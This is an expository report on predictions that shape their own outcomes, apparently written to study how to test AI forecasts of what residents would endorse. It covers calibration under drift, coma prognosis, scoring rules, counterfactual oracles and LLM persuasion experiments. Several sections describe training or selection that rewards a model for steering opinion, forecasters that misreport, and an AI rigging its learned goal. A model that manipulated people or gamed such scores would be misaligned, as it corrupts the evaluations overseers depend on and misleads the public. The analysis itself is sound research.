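| 75% | 74% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

No fixed forecast is exactly right, but suppose the predictor chooses at random between 50% and 50.1%. After a forecast of 50%, the probability of a yes is 51%, one point above the forecast. After 50.1%, it is 49.1%, one point below. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%, so the errors cancel. A test that weights the two forecasts very differently could detect the errors, but a test that varies smoothly with the forecast weights them almost equally. As the second forecast moves closer to 50%, the predictor passes every such smooth test to any desired precision.

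The forecast's average squared error is about 0.25, the same as always predicting a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin. It explains none of the variation in outcomes, and no forecast in this example scores worse. Forecasts of 0% or 100% would have an error of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such settings has to steer outcomes as well as match them.

For a test of endorsement, the example supports a different conclusion, that forecasts can be accurate without revealing anything about the residents. Suppose a model can bring support for the congestion charge to within a point of whatever it forecasts. A model that forecasts about 50% would pass the calibration tests, and one that forecasts 100% would get a nearly perfect score, whether independently informed support was 20% or 80%. Perdomo notes that someone looking at data from a calibrated predictor of this kind could easily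 believe that it had no influence and was simply very good.

Real drift is presumably weaker than this, so calibration on data that the predictor helped to produce can still be useful. It can show that a model predicts the results of studies that use its own briefings, which helps an organizer who will always use the model for both. It doesn't show that the predictions describe something that was true of people before the study.

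### When the briefing acts instead of the forecast

In most of this theory, the forecast itself influences the outcome, as when voters read a poll or a bank uses a risk score to set an interest rate. In a validation study with a sealed forecast, the briefing influences the outcome instead. The forecast looks like a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, but the model that made it also wrote the briefing.

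This undermines the reassuring result about retraining. Suppose the city seals a forecast of 70% support, uses the model's briefing, and observes 67%. It then corrects the forecast to 67% but keeps the briefing, and every later study also gives 67%. Changing the sealed number has no effect on the answers, so in the theory's terms ε is 0 and the forecast is not performative. Retraining converges in one step, but the forecast stays 12 points away from independently informed support. In the earlier table, the true error shrank only because the model's influence followed each new forecast. To get that effect here, the city would have to retrain the model itself and have it write a new briefing each time.

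The framework can still describe this situation if θ stands for the whole model, including both how it writes and what it forecasts. The distribution map doesn't depend on any particular mechanism, so the definitions of stability, learning and steering still apply. The theorems carry over less easily. The error of a large language model doesn't have the simple bowl shape that the retraining theorem requires. Perdomo's proof also assumes that the outcome depends only on the person and the forecast, but when the forecast is sealed, the same person with the same forecast could give different answers depending on which of two briefings they receive.

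Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the economists of the 1950s studied one public forecast that moved a whole market, whereas in machine learning separate predictions usually affect separate people. A briefing that every participant reads is closer to the public forecast, while a chatbot that adapts its arguments to each participant is closer to the machine learning case. An organizer would find it harder to summarize the chatbot's influence in a single number.

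The framework also lacks the comparison that a test of endorsement needs most. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that some model is always in use in Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues' version, so the effect of having a model rather than none is undefined. The paper adds the missing case and defines a baseline predictor, which forecasts what would happen without the model. The counterpart here is a forecast of what people would conclude after an independent briefing. The baseline predictor doesn't minimize performative risk, so a developer who chooses models by that measure can reject it, just as the 55% forecast scored worse than both alternatives.

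## What coma prognosis shows about predictions that are acted on

The best-documented case of a prediction distorting its own test comes from intensive care. Many patients resuscitated after their heart stops stay in a coma because their brain lost its oxygen supply, and doctors run tests to predict whether they will recover. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a fictional 62-year-old patient called Hans. The tests point to severe brain damage, so his doctors and family decide to withdraw life support, and Hans dies. Researchers evaluating one of the tests then count its prediction as correct, and they would have done so even if Hans could have recovered with more time.

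### Hidden mistakes

A prognosis can be right or wrong in four ways, but researchers only ever see one kind of error.

| Prognosis | Patient would have recovered with treatment | Patient would not have recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, so doctors withdraw life support | Dies, and the wrong prediction looks correct | Dies, and the prediction looks correct |
| Good, so doctors continue treatment | Recovers, and the prediction looks correct | Does not recover, and the error is visible |

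Mertens and colleagues call a poor prognosis *transformative* if acting on it kills a patient who would have recovered, and *operative* if the patient would have done badly anyway. Most people worry about the transformative cases, because someone dies unnecessarily. But nobody can tell the two kinds apart, so researchers can't use either to work out a test's false positive rate, the share of patients who could recover whom the test marks as hopeless. Some studies report a rate of 0%. For one widely used test, which checks whether signals from a nerve in the arm reach the brain's cortex, the estimated rate is 7.7% after adjusting for withdrawal of life support, well above what most studies report.

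Doctors also get lopsided feedback. They see patients who survive with severe brain damage after an optimistic prognosis, but when they withdraw life support after a pessimistic one, they never see which patients would have recovered. Mertens and colleagues think this pushes doctors toward pessimism. De-Arteaga and Elmer (2023) point out in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* that a prognosis can also start out right and become wrong as treatment improves. If doctors keep withdrawing life support from a certain kind of patient, they won't find out that such patients can now recover.

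Hiding a new test's results from the doctors only partly solves the problem. Suppose an established test wrongly indicates that a patient has no hope of recovery, the doctors withdraw life support, and the patient dies. If the new test makes the same mistake, its prediction is counted as correct even though nobody acted on it. A sealed forecast has the same weakness if it rests on the same assumptions as the briefing.

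Researchers could test poor prognoses by continuing to treat the patients who receive them, but Mertens and colleagues argue that this would often be inhumane, because a credible poor prognosis means that the patient may survive in a condition they would never have accepted. Researchers could do more about the problem without prolonging treatment. Khaliq, Pomar Forero and colleagues reviewed 221 studies published up to the end of 2022 in *Do Neuroprognostic Studies in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors Report Factors*. About half of the studies mentioned self-fulfilling prophecies, and 19% also reported taking steps to address them. Only one study excluded the test it was investigating from the judgments that informed decisions to withdraw treatment.

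### Patients who stayed on life support

In some places, doctors rarely or never withdraw life support, for legal or cultural reasons. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) used patients from such places as a comparison group. They started with 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support more than three days after the cardiac arrest because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The controls were 1,220 patients from studies in South Korea and Italy who had stayed on life support.

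For each patient, the researchers estimated the probability of withdrawal, known as a *propensity score*, from characteristics such as age, how long the heart had stopped and whether anyone saw the collapse. They then paired each withdrawal patient with the control whose score was closest. Both patients in a pair had to have the same number of warning signs from the European guidelines, such as absent reflexes or a severely abnormal brain-wave recording (EEG). The researchers used each control only once and left a patient unmatched if no control was close enough. They found matches for 60% of the patients in the Korean data and 33% in the Italian data.

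A good outcome meant that the patient could manage basic daily activities independently after six months.

| Matched pairs | Good outcome, withdrawal | Good outcome, controls | Survival with poor outcome, withdrawal | Survival with poor outcome, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korea (133) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more signs, Italy (69) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 (25%) |
| All patients, Korea (298) | 1 (0.3%) | 55 (18%) | 4 (1%) | 41 (14%) |
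| All patients, Italy (166) | 0 | 43 (26%) | 2 (1%) | 37 (22%) |

For patients with two or more warning signs, the matched controls supported the pessimistic prognosis. None of these controls had a good outcome, and those who survived were severely disabled. Among controls without two recorded signs, 37% of the 148 in the Korean comparison and 46% of the 94 in the Italian one had good outcomes. The study's abstract gives 18 to 26% as the rate of good outcomes for patients with an unclear prognosis, but those figures are shares of all matched controls.

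These rates may overstate how many of the patients would have recovered well if life support had continued. The researchers could match patients only on what the studies had recorded, and the doctors who withdrew life support may have noticed something else. The controls include people whom no doctor had given up on. The trials also selected and treated patients differently from the Korean and Italian studies. When the researchers compared all eligible patients instead of only those whose life support ended, 31 to 32% had a good outcome in both the trials and the Korean and Italian studies. But that comparison could easily miss an effect of withdrawal, because the researchers estimated that about 88 of the withdrawal patients would otherwise have done well, which is only about 3% of the 2,768 eligible patients in the two trials.

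Newer data support the two-sign rule, with one exception. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 German patients who stayed on life support for at least the first four weeks, and 33 of them had a good outcome a year later. Single signs in the first week were often misleading. Among patients who went on to do well, 5 of 29 had absent reflexes and 2 of 19 had one of the worst EEG patterns. The exception was a patient who had both signs and still did well, though both had disappeared by the second week. Nobody who still had two or more signs at the last tests within 14 days had a good outcome, but that group had only 16 patients. The study also left out 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early and whose test results were worse on average.

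### Counting withdrawal as missing data

Researchers who have no comparison group can still change how they count the deaths. In *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) analyzed data on 1,254 comatose patients at two US medical centers, 29% of whom woke up, in two ways. They first used a Cox regression, which estimates how likely a patient who is still comatose is to wake up at each point in time. When doctors withdrew life support, the researchers *censored* the patient, meaning that they used the data up to that moment and treated the rest as unknown. They also used a logistic regression, which predicts only whether a patient will wake up. For this model, they counted patients who died after withdrawal as not having woken up.

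The logistic model predicted systematically worse outcomes for patients with a higher risk of withdrawal. It was trained partly on doctors' decisions, as if they were facts about the patients' brains. The Cox model still ranked patients well, with an *AUC* of 0.93 at the first center and 0.83 at the second. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who woke above one who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

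Censoring can also mislead, because it assumes that patients whose life support ended would have woken at the same rate as patients with the same measurements who stayed on it. If doctors used information missing from the data to withdraw support from the patients with the worst prospects, the Cox model is too optimistic. The gap between the two models shows that the counting rule matters, but not which model is more accurate.

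In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues studied 2,391 patients at one US center. They classed 26% as good outcomes and 60% as uncertain. The uncertain patients had died after life support was withdrawn, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. If all of them could have recovered, the share of good outcomes would have been as high as 86%. To narrow that range, the researchers asked 38 experts to review the 1,431 uncertain cases in small groups. Every reviewer put the chance of recovery below 1% in 36% of cases and at 1% or more in 16%, and in the rest they disagreed. In 86% of cases, all the reviewers put it below 10%. However, the experts knew that these patients had died, and they had learned from the same lopsided feedback as other doctors.

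### A model that scores better while patients do worse

Decisions based on a prediction can mislead researchers even when they are less extreme than withdrawing life support. The AUC measures a model's *discrimination*, which is how well its scores rank people who have the outcome above people who don't. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that a model can keep or improve its discrimination after doctors start using it, even when its use harms patients.

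Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people, so it decides to keep treating those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though they benefit from it most. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Slow-growing tumors don't respond to radiotherapy, and 60% of these patients survive six months either way. With fast-growing tumors, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model learned from data collected when everyone was treated, so it predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumors and 40% for fast-growing ones. The hospital treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

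| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Total survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| After: only predictions above 50% get it | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. If the hospital had instead treated nobody at first and then used the model to give radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumors, 20 more people would have survived and the AUC would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only discrimination might stop using a model that was saving lives.

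A calibration check would reveal the harm in this example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on the old data and after doctors start using it, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Each group's survival rate matched the same prediction both times, so the rate didn't change. Either the doctors treated that group as before, or the change in treatment had no effect.

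Retraining the model on the new data would hide the harm completely. The model would predict 20% for fast-growing tumors, and these patients would still fall below the cutoff. Its predictions would then be calibrated, but 20 people in every 200 would continue to die unnecessarily.

The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic, a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and the same mix of patients before and after the model is introduced. In this setting, you can't tell from a model's accuracy on the old data whether using it will help or harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get access to the model and comparing patients' outcomes with and without it.

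### What carries over to endorsement

The main lesson for a test of reflective endorsement is to include a comparison group in which nobody acted on the prediction. King and Mertens illustrate this with two police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime, so the forecasts look accurate. The other keeps patrol levels the same and soon notices that the forecasts are wrong. In the congestion-charge study, residents who read an independent briefing would be the comparison group, like the second captain's precinct. Organizers can also choose these residents at random, which is much harder to justify with life support. Reading a different briefing harms nobody, so a developer has less excuse than a doctor for leaving out the comparison.

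The result about calibration also applies here, except that staying calibrated is now a good sign. A medical model that stays calibrated has failed to improve anyone's treatment. But if a forecast of 55% matches support both among residents who read an independent briefing and among those who read the model's own, the model's briefing hasn't shifted overall support, which is what the organizers hope for.

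Censoring, which means treating later outcomes as missing, is less useful here. It works in hospitals because some similar patients stay on life support for longer. If everyone in a validation study reads the model's briefing at the start, censoring their later answers would leave no data about informed opinion.

The two cases also differ in how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Withdrawing life support makes a poor outcome certain, which amounts to a drift of 1 for pessimistic predictions, while optimistic predictions can still turn out visibly wrong. A briefing can distort the result whether the forecast is high or low, but it usually moves people only part of the way toward the forecast, so a large enough sample could still detect some of the error.

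Endorsement also differs from death in being neither observable nor final. Whether a resident endorses the charge depends on how and when someone asks. Organizers can give the same residents an independent briefing a month later and ask again, an option that Hans's doctors lack. Some residents may change their minds, which would reveal part of the first briefing's influence. Others may keep a view that they would never have formed without the first briefing.

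## Whether predictors are rewarded for influence

The slant in the model's congestion-charge briefing could be an accident that nothing in its training rewarded. But if the developer uses the results of validation studies to improve the model, the model can raise its score by steering people as well as by learning about them. Training can then strengthen this influence even if nobody intends it.

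### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

A news site that is scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study such changes that an algorithm causes in its own data. They call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve the score. A present incentive is *revealed* if the training method would learn that behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* if it would not. A developer may therefore see no problem for a long time, then reveal an incentive that was already present by switching to a new training method.

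They demonstrate this with a simple task. At each step, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the forecast for one of them goes above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step. The high forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier to predict. Under ordinary training, which adjusts the forecasts to reduce the current error, systems almost never learned to make the high forecast. They then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to make the high forecast, although the scoring rule had not changed.

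In a simulated news site, population-based training raised accuracy faster and changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in systems with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker systems can't find the incentive. The researchers built the effect of articles on readers into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can increase influence but doesn't measure how much influence real news sites have.

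A developer could easily set up the same kind of selection without noticing. Suppose ten versions of a model each write a briefing for a new group of residents, and the developer keeps the versions whose forecasts appear most accurate. A version whose briefings pull readers toward its forecasts has an advantage, even if no version was trained to persuade. Drift that grows over rounds of selection would be one sign of this, since there is no particular reason for accidental influence to grow.

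Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by *context swapping*, which moves each system between separate copies of its environment so that it rarely benefits from changes it made itself. This mostly worked in the simple tasks but not in the simulated news site. The equivalent here would be to test each version's forecast on residents who read another version's briefing. Swapping would help less if all the versions shared the same beliefs about congestion charges, because their briefings would all lean the same way.

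### What scoring rules reward

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Squared error is proper. But the standard theory assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Chan showed that when it does, a proper scoring rule can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

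In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is public. They prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest forecast can score better than an honest one, even when exactly one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

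In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI published 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would then match the forecast. Under their formula for how readers respond, a forecast of 100% has the lowest expected squared error, although the probability of a run is then 94.6%. Its expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecasts of 10% and 90%. Training on this score would therefore favor announcing that a run is certain, even though the bank might otherwise have survived.

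The strength of the incentive depends on the drift. The table shows the best-scoring public forecast in the congestion-charge example, assuming that forecasts are scored by squared error on each resident's answer and that independently informed support is 55%.

| Drift (α) | Best-scoring forecast | Support after that forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 55% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 59% |
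| 0.6 | 100% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 91% |

At a drift of 0.2, the score barely rewards exaggeration, but above about 0.5 it favors forecasting unanimous support.

A different scoring rule can fix this for yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, some rule brings the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as the developer likes. But such a rule has to penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might predict well near 67% and badly near 50%. When a question has three or more possible outcomes, as in a survey that allows "for", "against" and "undecided", no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be this close to an honest one.

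Sealing the forecast stops it from directly affecting the answers, so an honest forecast scores best for any given briefing. But the score also depends on which briefing the model writes. Suppose a balanced briefing leads to 55% support and a one-sided briefing leads to 95%, and the model forecasts both results correctly. Its expected squared error is 0.2475 with the balanced briefing and 0.0475 with the one-sided one, so training on the score would favor the one-sided briefing even though both forecasts are honest.

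### Forecasts conditional on the response

Some questions about the future have no correct answer unless the forecaster specifies how people will respond to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of forecasting Covid-19 cases. If a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, there will be few cases, and if a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing, there will be many, so either forecast is wrong. The forecaster can instead give two forecasts, one for cases with distancing and one for cases without it, and both can be correct. This works if the forecast affects cases only through the distancing policy and no hidden factor affects both the policy and the number of cases.

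In a validation study, the response is the organizers' choice of briefing. The model could forecast 55% support after an independent briefing and 67% after the model's own briefing. Both forecasts could be correct, and the 12-point gap would be the model's estimate of its own influence.

A conditional forecast has a well-defined target, but ordinary scoring rules can still reward a forecaster for misreporting it. Suppose an event has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B, and a decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives A a 20% chance leads the decision-maker to B, where the correct forecast of 25% has an expected squared error of about 0.19. The false forecast for A is never tested because the decision-maker doesn't take A.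 Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids this problem in general.

They give two remedies. One pays the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. This is a bad fit for endorsement, since a city that wanted the charge to be popular would be paying the model to persuade people. The other scores only the gap between the forecast and the actual frequency, and removes the part of the error that comes from the outcome being hard to predict. For a yes-or-no question with n people who all got the same briefing, the score is

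(observed share − forecast)² − observed share × (1 − observed share)/(n − 1)

where lower is better. With 500 residents, forecasting 100% and observing 91% gives about 0.008, while forecasting 55% and observing 55% gives slightly less than zero. The model no longer gains by making everyone agree. But forecasting 70% and observing 67% gives only 0.0005, even though the forecast is 15 points away from independently informed opinion. This score removes the reward for making people uniform and leaves the reward for pulling them toward the forecast. To check the forecast for the independent briefing, the organizers have to give that briefing to some residents, and the model's forecasts must not affect who gets it.

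### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worried that a very capable oracle could use its answers to manipulate people, so they designed a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer.

1. Someone asks about a quantity that an automatic system will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit.
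2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it, which they call an *erasure*, happens only rarely.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. People read the answer only after that.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

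An answer that nobody reads can't change the outcome, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it. People usually do read the answer, and they get a forecast of what would have happened if they hadn't.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, the company earned 7.8 instead. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the public ones. This was intended, because the network was predicting what profits would be if investors did not see its predictions.

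To apply this to endorsement, the organizers have to withhold both the forecast and the model's briefing. Hiding only the forecast would change nothing if it was already sealed. The model writes a forecast and a briefing for each group of residents, and the organizers select some of the groups at random. In those groups, they discard the model's briefing, hand out an independent one, and score the forecast against the residents' answers. The other groups read the model's briefing, and the developer never uses their answers for training. A forecast of 70% then misses by 15 points no matter how persuasive the model's briefing is.

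Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle may then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. For the same reason, a similar model shouldn't write the replacement briefing. A discarded briefing also earns no reward, so this training doesn't make the model's briefings clearer or more complete, a problem their oracle doesn't have. The developer needs another way to judge briefings, such as having experts check them for errors and omissions, because rewarding a briefing for what its readers conclude would bring back the original problem.

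The same paper's other design, a *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This restriction is practical for a forecast, which can be a single number, but hardly for a briefing.

### When a system chooses whom to ask

Influence matters more if the AI will later pursue whatever goal it learns from people, because it may do better by steering them toward an easy goal. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child gets a reward of 10 for pursuing banking and 1 for pursuing medicine, because banking is easier. How much the child can influence the answer depends on what the parents would say.

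| What the parents would say | What happens when the child chooses whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | The child discovers an answer that was already settled | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | The choice can affect the answer, but can't make banking more likely on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
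| The mother will say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this | The child picks the career by picking the parent | Riggable |

Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't change. It is *unriggable* if the learner's actions can't change the goal it expects to end up with on average. A learner can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the flip, it can take an action that will make it want the other side to win instead. White and black remain equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI gains by reversing its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

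An AI that writes the briefing and then carries out whatever residents endorse resembles the child who knows what each parent will say. If canceling the congestion charge is easier than running it well, the AI can do better by writing a briefing that turns residents against the charge. The developer could prevent this by defining the goal as what residents would endorse after an independent briefing, regardless of what they say after reading the AI's. This assumes that the independent briefing settles what residents would endorse, as the parents' agreement settles the child's question. But two careful teams of writers can produce different levels of support, so the organizers still have to choose a team. Once they have chosen, the AI can't influence the answer.

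### Answering with a set

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody reads its answer, a condition that anyone reading the answer knows is false. People consult oracles to be informed, so Heitzig accepts that the answers will influence them. Heitzig's concern is that several different answers may each come true if announced, so a system that chooses among them is deciding what happens.

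In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer too. If the oracle announces 0.1 or 0.9, the announcement makes that probability correct. The same is true of 0.8, but it is unstable, since announcing a slightly different number would lead away from it. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities and have no choice about which set. People who receive a set might act on all of its values or only some of them. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from any of these reactions, including the reaction to getting no answer. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which always exists.

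If the oracle said nothing, the startup would have a 0.4 chance of success. Announcing 0.4 would lower the chance to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it to about 0.23, and so on down to 0.1. If the answer has to be an interval, and announcing a range never causes a reaction that none of its individual values would cause, the oracle reports 0.1 to 0.4. Heitzig's own calculation allows any set and assumes that ambiguity unsettles the founder. It gives every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. Neither answer includes 0.8 or 0.9, because the process starts too low to reach them. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling value gives 0.1 to 0.9, which is more even-handed but gives the founder very little information.

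The interval method can be sensitive to its starting point. In the version of the congestion-charge example where residents follow the crowd, forecasts of 40%, 55% and 70% all come true. The method reports just 55% if support without a forecast is 55%, but 56% to 70% if it is 56%. It also requires information about how people would react to sets the oracle never announces, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate this.

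The objection to counterfactual answers is strong when a city wants to know what will happen after it publishes a forecast. It is much weaker for a validation study, because what residents would conclude without the model's help is itself a counterfactual question. Heitzig's method also doesn't cover how a model should write a briefing. A rule can pick out the smallest set of numbers, but there is no comparable rule for choosing which facts to include or which argument to put first.

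### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose removing the reward for influence from training. Their predictor learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed dataset, and training must not favor a version because of what happens, or would happen, when people use its answers. They call this *consequence-invariant* training. This rules out the selection described earlier, because a developer can't choose between versions by how accurate they are after release.

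The predictor can still forecast its own effects. It treats a published answer as an *intervention*, a change to the world from outside, and estimates what would follow. If several answers would come true once published, separate software chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. Heitzig suggests the smallest-set rule as one such criterion, though the rule gives a set and this software would publish a single answer.

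The formal definition uses symmetry. Consequence-invariant training must behave the same way after any swap of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged, provided the predictor's starting assumptions treat the swapped futures as equally likely. It therefore can't favor one of these futures over another. In one example, a number moves up or down at random, and published predictions affect which way it goes. A predictor that treats the two directions symmetrically can't steer the number toward +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer toward −5 in the same way. It could still steer the number toward 0, since swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is.

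The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, provided such predictors are rare initially and training doesn't make them much more common. It covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but not honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The proposal is also some way from current practice. It requires a dataset that separates facts from claims someone made, but doesn't give a complete method for producing one, and the predictor doesn't start from an existing language model.

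When a model predicts what people will endorse, the main problem left after removing rewards for influence is accidental influence. A model with no stake in the outcome could still wrongly predict that drivers always come to like congestion charges. If it also wrote the briefing that residents read, this error could raise support from 55% to 67% without any reward for persuasion. The developer could add the result to the data for a later model, labeled with the briefing. But to tell how much of the support came from the briefing, the developer would still need answers from people who had read something else.

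Penalizing the model whenever its briefing changes people's minds would give it an incentive to preserve their existing views. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from having no incentive to change people's preferences. They often prefer having no such incentive, because people should be free to change their minds after hearing good arguments. In the congestion-charge example, the penalty would favor leaving out the fact that the law reserves the money for buses.

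## How far language models move people's opinions

The drift of 0.8 in the congestion-charge example is invented. Persuasion experiments give some idea of how large a real drift could be, although they don't measure α directly. In most of them, researchers tell a language model to win people over to a position, then compare these people with a control group that discussed something else or nothing at all. A briefing, however, is meant to inform, and α depends on how the model's briefing differs from an independent one.

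### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that position, and rated it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further toward the model's position than the control group did. Those who had disagreed with the position at the start moved 15.2 points.

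The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points |
| Picking the best of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.3 points |
| Picking the best of at least 12 replies, commercial models | 0.6 points |
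| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

A second model predicted how much each candidate reply would change the participant's mind, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. An organizer who chooses among draft briefings by predicted agreement does much the same thing. The gain in persuasion was small for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

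A written briefing can change people's minds without a conversation. In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved people 3.6 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or personalized messages over a generic one. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found in three experiments with 4,829 people that written messages changed readers' attitudes to several policies, including a carbon tax, which is fairly similar to a congestion charge.

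Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*). Before the 2024 US presidential election, the chats shifted people by two to four points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, they shifted people by about ten points on average, according to the website Brewminate. The participants knew the model would try to persuade them.

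### Facts and falsehoods

Hackenburg and colleagues define *information density* as the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

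The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, according to a fact-checking model whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would move people's opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

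The falsehoods were probably a side effect. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, who worked on both this study and Lin and colleagues' election experiments, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Removing false claims from a briefing would therefore improve it but might leave most of its influence intact, so fact-checking may not be enough to make it safe.

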